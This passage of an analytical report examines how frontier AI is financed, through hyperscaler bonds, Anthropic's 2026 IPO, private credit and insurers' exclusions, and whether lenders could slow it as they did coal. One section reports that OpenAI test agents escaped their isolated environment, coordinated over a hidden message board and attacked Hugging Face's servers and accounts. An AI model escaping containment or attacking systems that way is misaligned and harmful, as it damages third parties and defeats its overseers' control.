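| Anthropic | Little so far in 2026, perhaps much more later | Chip and cloud companies, investment funds, the public |
| OpenAI | Unknown, as it publishes no full accounts | Investment groups, chip and cloud companies |
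| Companies that own chips or data centres and lease them out | Nearly all | A few private credit firms, bond investors, banks |

### Cloud companies that have started to borrow

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet own much of the computing power that AI runs on. Investors call them hyperscalers. Alphabet and Meta also train frontier models. The five will invest about $772 billion in 2026, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German article that summarises research by the credit rating agency Fitch. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 add up to about $1.13 trillion. Some of this spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI.

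Until 2024 the five companies together sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year. They sold about $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion in 2026 up to 11 November, or 36% of the year's investment. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to pay for 35% of their investment in 2027, roughly the same share as this year. The data firm LSEG counts a higher total for 2026, $370.7 billion by 4 November, which would be nearly half of the year's investment. Most of the remaining money comes from earnings, but Meta also hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

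By LSEG's figure, the five companies account for about a fifth of the bonds sold this year by American companies with good credit ratings, The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports. The total, $1.88 trillion, is already a record. In *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026), the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown puts hyperscalers at only 8% of this year's dollar bonds. It does not explain its method, and may be counting fewer companies or a wider market.

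The lenders are much less concentrated than the borrowers. Thousands of funds, insurers and pension schemes buy these bonds. A fund that tracks a bond index must hold whatever is in it, and a company's weight in the index grows as it borrows more. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that hyperscalers made up about 3% of the main indices of highly rated American bonds in September. Managers of a tracker fund who object to what Amazon is building would have to switch the fund to a different index to avoid Amazon's bonds.

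Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may set the pace of AI. He runs the North American business in highly rated bonds at the investment firm Invesco, so he is one of the people who would have to refuse to lend. If the five companies had planned to fund 35% of $1.13 trillion in 2027 spending with bonds, and every bond investor refused, they would lose about $395 billion. They would have about $734 billion left, 5% less than they are spending in 2026, so they would keep building but stop expanding the pace. They could replace some of the money by selling shares or paying less to shareholders. Oracle, the smallest of the five, would probably suffer most.

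### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Six chip and cloud companies (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led more than 20 underwriting banks, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

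Anthropic had needed surprisingly little of its investors' money by the end of June 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of 2025, computing cost twice the company's revenue, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later it cost 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

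Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.3 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes the notes, was $567 million in the third quarter.

Most of Anthropic's need for money is still to come. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that by 30 September the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. In October, The New York Times counted a lower total of up to $807 billion. That total includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver, so the company may end up spending less than the headline figure.

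Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion over a year without growth, which is slightly less than the amount due even before staff costs. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more. Together, these are more than three times the commitments due in the coming year.

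The other $825.6 billion comes later. Spread evenly over nine years, it would be about $92 billion a year, well above current revenue. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet these commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future business as of June, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Five customers bring in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

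Investors who wanted to slow Anthropic by withholding money would therefore have had to do so before November 2026. They will get another chance only if its revenue grows more slowly than its costs, or if the company decides to expand even faster.

### Suppliers who are also investors

Anthropic's chip and cloud suppliers matter more than any bank because they provide both money and compute. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, according to Herrera and Kahn. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a competitor of Anthropic, will receive about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, equal to more than half of the $69.8 billion due over the 12 months.

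Amazon is lending money to Anthropic, which will use much of it to buy from Amazon. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes. It also offers a credit line, which becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute and closes 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that about $15 billion remained on that line in July. In return, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

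If Amazon refused to continue its support, Anthropic could lose a lender and a source of compute at once. No bond investor could cause both losses. But Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price, so they have more to lose by refusing than any bank that dropped a coal client did.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not gone public by December 2026. In June it said it had confidentially submitted a prospectus to regulators but that a listing might take a while. It will probably list in 2027, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Your AI Reference (2026), a site without named authors, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. The Japanese investment group SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round the year before. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second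 quarter, when Anthropic made a small operating profit. That suggests OpenAI depends more on outside money than Anthropic does, though outsiders can't tell how much more until OpenAI publishes its accounts.

State-owned investment funds also supply some of the money. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. These funds answer to governments, so campaigners in New York or London have little influence over them.

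The underwriters look like an easier target because fewer of them hold lead roles. Goldman Sachs has the lead role in the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary by a former Goldman employee. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, raised $85.7 billion in June. A refusal by Goldman would embarrass a developer, but more than 20 other banks were already working on Anthropic's sale, and several of them could have led it.

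### Data-centre builders and private credit

Some of the borrowing for AI is done by companies that investment firms set up solely to own chips or a data centre. Such a company borrows most of the purchase price, leases the equipment to an AI developer or cloud company, and repays its lenders from the rent. This is close to project finance, because the lenders depend on one tenant's rent and on what the equipment would fetch if the tenant left.

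In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were seeking lenders for a deal of this kind worth roughly $36 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The new company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. It would sell two sets of senior notes, worth $6 billion and $25 billion, and $4.5 billion of junior notes, which would take losses before the senior notes. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would cover part of the senior lenders' loss if used chips were worth less than expected. Augment, which runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, could not confirm in June that the deal had closed.

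Under this arrangement, a bank with a rule against lending to Anthropic could buy the senior notes without breaking that rule, because the borrower would be a company that owns chips and leases them to Anthropic. An exclusion policy for AI would need to cover leases as well as loans to have much effect.

Apollo also has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers to SpaceX, according to Reuters. Meta used a similar structure in October 2025 for Hyperion, a large data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the project, which raised about $27 billion in bonds. Pimco, a large bond investor, bought about $18 billion of them.

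These builders rely almost completely on outside finance because they earn nothing until tenants start paying rent. Their lenders also seem more concentrated than the hyperscalers', with the same few firms arranging the largest deals and a single buyer sometimes taking most of the debt. Nobody can measure this concentration well because many of the loans are private. Hargreaves Lansdown notes that some ordinary bond funds also hold AI debt indirectly, through utilities, data-centre operators and bonds backed by leases.

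### Lenders who feared losses

Bond investors have charged AI borrowers higher interest rather than refusing to lend. In September 2026, borrowers connected with AI paid about 115 basis points more than the US government, compared with 78 for highly rated companies overall, according to *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026), a German article that cites Goldman Sachs and Reuters. Part of this gap is probably due to the length of the loans. Fitch finds that 28% of the hyperscalers' new debt runs for more than 20 years, and longer bonds usually pay more in any industry.

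Meta's borrowing is a better guide because it shows the same company at two dates. In early November, Meta sold a bond due in 2056 at a yield 2.2 percentage points above government bonds, a gap about 0.9 points wider than on a similar bond in April. Paying an extra 0.9 points on all $25 billion of the dollar bonds it sold that month would have cost $225 million a year, about 0.1% of the $212 billion that analysts expect it to invest in 2027.

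Oracle has more reason to worry. In October, the price of insuring its debt against default for five years reached a record 3.25% a year, or about $325,000 annually for every $10 million of debt. The prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta also set records but were far lower.

Investors may also run out of room for one borrower's debt, even if they think the borrower is safe. An American national bank generally cannot lend any one customer more than 15% of its capital unless it holds extra security. A bank with $20 billion of capital could therefore lend a hyperscaler at most $3 billion, and one with $300 billion could lend $45 billion. Bond funds have limits too. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that credit strategists think the size and unpredictability of AI borrowing are straining investors' portfolios. One asset manager told Reuters that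 investors were "starved for anything ex-hyperscaler". When the insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds in September, investors bid more than $65 billion.

These limits apply whatever the borrower does. They could still slow AI, because Goldman expects the hyperscalers to borrow up to $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. Victoria Fernandez of the investment firm Crossmark told Reuters that investors have so far bid for more of these bonds than the companies had for sale.

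A clearer refusal came in a private deal in December 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not back a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to lease for OpenAI's use. Lenders had asked for stricter terms because Oracle's rising debt worried them. Oracle replied that the developer had chosen another partner and that the project was on schedule. Whichever account is right, the dispute was over money, and Blue Owl went on financing data centres for other tenants.

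### Insurers who would not cover AI mistakes

Insurers went further than lenders and began to exclude AI from some cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them sell policies that exclude claims arising from AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion was broad enough to apply to almost any use of the technology. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

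The insurers' reason was that losses from AI are hard to predict. An insurer can cover thousands of shops against fire because few of them burn down in the same year. But if thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one fault could harm them all at once. If 10,000 insured firms each lost $1 million, the claims would come to $10 billion. An executive at Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

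Most of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, and data centres can still be insured against fire. The exclusions also do not threaten a developer's right to operate, whereas an American coal mine can lose that right if it loses its liability insurance. Anthropic could pay a $1 billion claim out of cash. The exclusions could hurt it more through its customers. Companies that pay by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and some may use AI less if they must pay for its mistakes themselves.

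### What campaigners have asked for

Refusals to fund frontier AI because of harm to the public are much harder to find than refusals over losses. The most prominent attempt to use investors' influence came from Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds with about $330 billion in assets. On 15 October 2026 he wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urging him to pause the company's IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. A month earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Levine argued that he should be as careful about the timing of the IPO, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

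Levine asked Anthropic to wait, but did not say the city's funds would refuse to invest. They had only about $7 million in the company at the time, through private equity funds. Once Anthropic joins the Russell 3000, an index the city follows for some of its investments, the funds will become shareholders automatically unless their trustees decide to exclude it, as they did with owners of fossil fuel reserves.

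His timing was better than that of most coal campaigners, who mostly asked funds to sell existing shares. Nearly all the shares in Anthropic's IPO were new, so a fund that declined to buy them would have withheld money directly from the company. But if the city's funds had planned to put 0.5% of their assets into the sale and then refused, Anthropic would have lost only about $1.7 billion of demand, or 2% of the offering.

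Anthropic opened talks with Levine after the letter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which relies on a social media post. It listed five weeks later without the pause he had asked for. Demand was strong enough that Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares and priced them above the planned range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company also set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

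Shareholders who stay and vote for more caution will also have little influence. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the trust as a way to balance profit against the public benefit. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders or replace the directors the trust elects, so they cannot use the voting strategy that Broccardo, Hart and Zingales recommend.

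On the day of Anthropic's listing, protesters gathered outside Nasdaq in Times Square. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that several of the groups were climate campaigns, including Climate Defiance and the New York branch of the Sunrise Movement. The protesters were worried about surveillance, jobs, hospitals replacing staff with AI, and the environment, but some of their main arguments were about money. James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said that Anthropic threatened people's pension funds because AI was a worse bubble than housing in 2008.

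*Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one of the organisers, Stop Funding Billionaires, warned that insiders could cash out while ordinary people's retirement savings stayed in slower-moving index funds. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year, though some could sell part of their holdings earlier. The warning is still fair about index funds, which cannot sell a share just because it looks overpriced.

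In a statement, the protest organisers asked for a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout if the bubble burst. Police arrested at least four protesters, and the shares opened at $111.50, a third above the IPO price. The organisers were addressing developers and governments, whereas coal campaigners asked banks to refuse particular loans, such as one for a new power station.

Lawsuits may do more to make public harm a reason for lenders to hold back. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In October, prosecutors from eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding risks and using inadequate safeguards. If a court ordered either company to pay very large damages, even a bank or insurer that cared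 only about its own losses would have a reason to refuse to finance or insure that company.

New laws could have the same effect. After the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, investors worried about tougher AI regulation and slower data-centre building. Fitch warns that stricter conditions in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which have more than half of the planned American data centres, could delay projects. Because a data centre earns no rent until it opens, a lender might turn down a project in one of those states without taking any view on AI.

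## Is frontier AI more like coal or more like oil and gas?

So far, lenders and insurers have held back from AI mostly where they feared losing money themselves. That fear helped start their retreat from coal, but coal was also shrinking, easy to replace, a small part of bank lending and far from the financial centres. Frontier AI has almost none of these weaknesses today. It could develop some of them if its growth slowed, and it has a few others that it does not share with coal or oil.

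### Growth and profits

American coal companies were losing sales when banks began to leave them. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to figures in Hindustan Times and Financial Express. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, though Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again. Demand for AI looks more like demand for oil and gas than for coal.

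Frontier AI companies' profits are a worse match for either industry. An oil major earns far more cash than it invests, while Anthropic hovers around breaking even and OpenAI seems to lose a lot of money. The nearest equivalent among fossil fuel companies is probably Venture Global, which raises billions to build LNG terminals before it can sell any gas from them. But an LNG company usually sells most of its gas 15 to 20 years ahead, which reassures its banks. The business that Anthropic's customers had signed up for by June was worth only about 1% of the spending that Anthropic had agreed to by September.

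Independent developers are therefore exposed if growth disappoints. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $100 billion, owes $90 billion for compute and spends $15 billion on everything else. It needs $5 billion from outside. If revenue is 10% lower, that need triples to $15 billion. A fall in the price of coal likewise left the hypothetical miner suddenly unable to manage without its banks.

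A downturn would give lenders more power over developers, but they might not use it to ask for caution. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), disappointing returns could lead companies to automate faster to justify what investors have already spent. Lenders worried about their money might want the same.

### Substitutes

A business that uses one developer's model can usually switch to another's without much trouble. This would protect a bank that refused to finance a single developer, because nobody could accuse it of depriving customers of AI. It would also make the refusal less useful, because a customer who moved from OpenAI to Google would give a rival developer revenue it could use to train its next model. Utilities that replaced coal with gas, by contrast, roughly halved their emissions per unit of electricity.

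Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by months. They give customers another fallback that is hard to restrict. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that once a model is public, there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside. Lenders have the same problem, since they can refuse to fund the next open model but can do nothing about those already released.

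People who debate AI risk online disagree about whether narrower AI could replace frontier models altogether, as gas replaced coal. Some argue that investors could give up fossil fuels only because solar power and batteries had become cheap, and that AI has no comparable substitute. Others reply that AI mostly does work that specialised software, junior staff or simpler models can also do, so customers could use those instead.

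Both comparisons are partly right, because they fit different customers. Coal and gas plants sell identical electricity, so a household never notices which one supplied it. Companies that pay for the newest AI model often need it because older ones fail at the task. But a company that uses it to summarise emails could probably switch to last year's model. The disruption from defunding frontier developers would depend on how their revenue divides between these two uses, which developers do not publish. The split also keeps changing, since a task that needs the best model this year may need only a cheap one next year.

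### What lenders would give up

Coal companies made up about 8% of the recorded lending of banks that adopted coal policies. Banks' AI business is larger and growing, through both the cloud companies' bonds and share sales like Anthropic's. Judged by the business banks would lose, AI is at least as hard to give up as oil and gas. The one thing that makes it easier is that the bond business is new, and banks did without most of it in 2024. But the borrowers are some of the world's largest companies, and a bank that refused to sell their bonds could lose their other business too.

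Investors have an even larger stake in AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the big pension and sovereign wealth funds own shares both in AI companies and in nearly every large company that uses AI to approve loans, set prices or hire staff. If a faulty model made the same bad decision at many of these companies at once, owning a variety of shares would not protect the funds from the loss. Coal was easy to drop because investors had little to lose. Leaving AI is unrealistic because their stake is so large, but that stake also gives them a better reason to ask hard questions of the companies they invest in.

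### Geography and politics

Coal's defenders lived mostly in mining regions, far from the banks, while some of frontier AI's strongest defenders are in national capitals. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and both governments want to lead in AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks democracies can slow down only so far because of a perceived need to stay ahead of China.

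An American bank that refused AI developers could face trouble sooner than one that refused coal. The August 2025 executive order covers any lawful business that has fallen out of favour, so it could apply to AI too. Chinese banks seldom restrict even coal, and they are unlikely to refuse an industry that their government is promoting.

Government support has limits, at least for individual companies. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus names the Pentagon as a risk to the company. Mining regions fought to keep their mines, but local opinion seems to run against data centres. Anthropic warned investors that public attitudes to data-centre expansion could affect its access to electricity and water. Local opposition can delay particular data centres, and lenders will notice, but it is unlikely to outweigh national support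 for the industry.

### A few developers and not enough chips

Green and Vallee had to track 486 coal companies. A bank that wanted to exclude frontier AI could list the developers by name on one page. Persuading a developer might also be quicker. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), a study of investor campaigns against global risks, notes that a company with a dominant founder can change direction fast if that person is convinced. Anthropic's seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, so convincing them could be enough.

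Refusing to fund AI developers may not slow the industry while chips are scarce, because other developers can buy the chips that the refused ones would have used. Developers compete for compute, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that richer rivals own data centres and have long-standing relationships with chip suppliers. Suppose factories can make 10 million advanced chips in a year and buyers want 12 million. If lenders refuse one developer and it cancels an order for 1 million chips, buyers who were still waiting take them, and the factories still sell all 10 million. The amount of compute in use falls only if refusals remove orders for more than 2 million chips. Over several years, though, weaker demand might discourage chipmakers from building factories, which could slow later growth.

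A chipmaker's refusal would be much more powerful than a lender's. Most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, and Anthropic told investors that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage. If TSMC set conditions on its sales, they would affect even companies that pay for everything from their own earnings, which a bank's lending conditions cannot do. But TSMC depends on these sales for revenue and bought shares in Anthropic, and any attempt to ration chips would quickly involve several governments.

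### The three numbers again

The formula used earlier for a coal miner and an oil major also works for AI if "investment" includes long-term rent for compute, since independent developers rent most of it.

| | Independent developer, refused by some banks and pension funds | Independent developer, refused by its chip and cloud suppliers | Large technology company, refused by some banks and pension funds |
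|---|---|---|---|
| Share of investment that depends on outside finance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Share of that finance that came from refusers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of the lost finance that nobody replaces | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share of investment lost | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.0035 |

Only the 0.35 comes from a published estimate, Goldman Sachs' forecast for the five largest cloud companies. The 0.6 is a guess for a developer that covers 40% of its spending from revenue. OpenAI may be close to that, but Anthropic's dependence over the next year is near zero because it has raised so much cash.

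The assumption that a tenth of buyers would refuse is generous, since New York City's pension funds could have withheld only about 2% of Anthropic's share sale in the earlier example. The low estimate of how much withheld money would go unreplaced is also based on that sale. Demand was high enough for Anthropic to enlarge it by 19%, so the other buyers could apparently have made up the difference if a tenth had refused.

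The figures for suppliers are the least certain. They are based on the assumptions that chip and cloud companies provide half of the developer's outside money and that few others could replace them.

If banks and pension funds refused to fund them, a developer planning to spend $100 billion would lose $600 million, and a technology company planning to spend $200 billion would lose about $700 million. As a share of planned spending, both losses are closer to the oil major's than to the miner's, which was almost a third of its investment. The developer would lose $18 billion if its suppliers refused instead.

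For the developer to lose as much as the miner, lenders and investors who supply 70% of its outside money would have to refuse to fund it, and three-quarters of that money would have to go unreplaced. For the technology company, those refusing would have to supply 90%, and none of it could be replaced. Independent developers therefore depend on outside finance in a way that oil majors do not, but defunding them would work only if enough of their financiers were willing to refuse.

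### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had used a hidden message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had reached outside networks during tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as May, and that OpenAI missed the warning.

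In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety team there, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. Later that month OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. *OpenAI's agents are still ransacking the web* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a pause on all research.

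Financiers seem to have done very little in response to the incidents. No bank, insurer or large fund appears to have publicly refused an AI developer because of them, although some lenders may have declined privately. Insurers had begun excluding AI claims months before the attack, so they were not responding to it. Bond investors asked AI borrowers for more interest in the autumn, but they said they were worried about the amount of debt. OpenAI ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, according to a September CNBC report cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, but that was the company's decision. Nvidia even bought Hugging Face.

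The clearest response from anyone who controls money came from New York City's comptroller, who wrote to Anthropic asking it to delay its share sale. The city's pension funds took years after Hurricane Sandy to act on coal, which was already a poor investment by then.

One reason for the quiet is that the incidents caused lenders and shareholders no measurable losses. An insurer or bank that cares only about its own losses has reason to act only if courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the largest developers would be unable to pay. But it also says courts probably would not hold developers liable for many harms that arise when AI agents interact, because it is hard to prove what caused them.

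The largest risk from frontier AI is also the easiest for investors to ignore. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they bid the price up. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* satirized this in September with an imaginary company whose board has a Calamity Calibration Committee. An investor who avoids Anthropic and buys government bonds would lose those too if everyone died, so the possibility gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A bank could compare coal with other loans and find it worse, but it can't make that comparison for a disaster that would destroy all its loans.

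Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. This might help a fund that already wanted to refuse funding, but it would not by itself give a lender a financial reason to refuse.

The calls to slow down still created an unusual opening. No large coal company asked its competitors to mine less, but several AI leaders say they would like to go slower and cannot do it alone. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's prospectus. The company will give outside evaluators access to its work but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

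A lender could in principle reduce this problem by putting the same safety terms in every AI loan, so that no borrower would lose ground to another by accepting them. But Google and Meta could fund much of their work without such loans, and Chinese developers could borrow at home. Banks that agreed on the terms together would also face antitrust accusations like those that followed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

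### Is there an AI version of a new coal plant?

Coal campaigners began with the projects hardest to defend, such as mountaintop mines and new power stations. A new coal plant was a good target because a bank could identify it before lending, the plant needed the loan, and refusing cost the bank little because few Western clients still wanted one. Most people concerned about the climate also agreed that coal was worse than the alternatives. A comparable target in AI would need to meet roughly the same tests.

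| Possible target | Can a lender identify it in advance? | Does it need outside money? | Main weakness as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre built for one developer | Yes | Nearly always | The same building can run harmless and dangerous models |
| A very large training run | Only if the developer discloses it | Not separately | The developer can pay for it from general funds |
| AI research done by AI with little human checking | Only with inside access | Not separately | Developers consider it central to their plans |
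| Fully autonomous weapons | Partly, from military contracts | Sometimes | Governments are the customers |
| Any project of a developer that refuses outside checks | Yes, if the checks are public | Yes, for independent developers | Developers may accept checks that are too weak to matter |

The training run is the obvious analogue of a coal project because it produces a more capable model. But developers don't take out a loan for each run, so a ban on project finance would do little, as it did with oil. AI research done by AI may be the most worrying item in the table, but it is also one of the hardest to refuse. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it would lose to rivals otherwise.

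The most practical target probably combines the first and last rows. Lenders to a data centre already depend on the tenant's rent, so they have a reason to care who the tenant is. They could make it a condition of the loan that the developer using the building allows independent evaluators in, much as banks require insurance on a power station. Like any exclusion policy for AI, this rule would have to cover leases as well as loans.

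Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that lenders could use. They want every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a dangerous project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An answer would count only if it named a person, gave a date and a number that others can measure, and described a power to stop projects that someone has used or tested, or admitted that nobody has used or tested it. Investors would publish which companies had answered, press the others to do so, and might eventually refuse to hold them.

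This is simpler to check than whether a model is safe. But three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have some stake in the proposal. They also accept that contract terms will bind only developers willing to sign them, and that laws will be needed to bind the rest.

Kemp and colleagues suggest starting even more gently with technology that has both good and bad uses. Investors would list the companies at risk of developing something harmful and the customers likely to misuse it, then agree guidelines with the companies. They would confront only companies that refused or broke the guidelines. This approach resembles the coal policies that let a utility keep borrowing if it had a plan to leave coal, and it has the same weakness, because somebody must judge whether a company's commitments are serious.

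### Writers who compared the two campaigns

Kemp and colleagues give the most systematic comparison. They argue that investor campaigns work best when they are well organised and have an obvious villain, a better place to put the money and real influence over the target. Their ratings for three risks are below.

| Risk | Campaign under way | Obvious villain | Better place to put the money | Investors' influence |
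|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | High | High | High |
| Nuclear war | Yes | High | Low | Medium |
| Advanced AI | No | Mixed | Mixed | Medium |

AI's rating is mixed because the companies that build the most dangerous systems also do much of the research on making them safe, so the same company may be both villain and hero. The ratings date from 2024 or earlier, and the protests at Anthropic's listing show that a campaign is now at least forming.

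The case of nuclear weapons qualifies the argument about substitutes. Nothing profitable replaces these weapons, but investors with about $1.5 trillion had excluded their makers, so a campaign can evidently spread without a substitute. It is much less clear that such a campaign can hurt its targets, since Kemp and colleagues accept that this one did the weapons makers little financial harm. They think the purpose is mainly to make an industry disreputable enough for governments to act, as campaigns against tobacco and landmines helped to do. They also think investors' tactics work best when companies are raising new money, for example through a first share sale. For AI, this suggests the tactics would work better on OpenAI's probable listing and on data-centre bonds than on Anthropic's shares, which now mostly pass from one investor to another.

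The best-known argument against copying the climate movement is *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in 2022. He imagined Exxon and Greenpeace belonging to one friendly community and going to the same parties, and said that AI safety researchers and AI companies lived like this. He gave several reasons why the researchers did not turn on the companies. He argued that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most sensitive to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead would then pass to firms that cared less about safety, or eventually to China. Safety researchers would also lose their jobs inside the companies and the goodwill of other AI researchers.

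The accounting above partly supports his first point. Refusing finance would hurt OpenAI more than Meta, because Meta can pay for much more from its earnings. The 2026 incidents weaken his assumption that the companies that worry most about safety are much safer, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had breaches. But a fair comparison is hard, because Anthropic found its incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests, and a careless company might not have looked.

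Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier development, used to work in environmental policy and draws the opposite lesson. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says the climate movement learned not to trust industry after Exxon lied about fossil fuels, and that all frontier companies are in the same race, whatever they say about safety. If he is right, campaigners have little reason to spare the better companies. According to *Corporate campaigns work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety has respected experts and some radical protesters, but few groups that put steady pressure on companies. The campaign against coal had such groups, and much of their work was reading bank policies and publishing rankings year after year.

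The comparison also makes some people in AI safety uncomfortable about their own investments. Many donors to the field own shares in AI companies, and critics say this is like a climate donor investing in oil. The usual defence is that the shares will be worth most if AI advances quickly, when money for safety work would be most useful. By Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning, selling the shares would hardly affect the companies, so the stronger objection is that owners may start hoping that AI development won't slow down.

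### Whether refusing finance could make AI less safe

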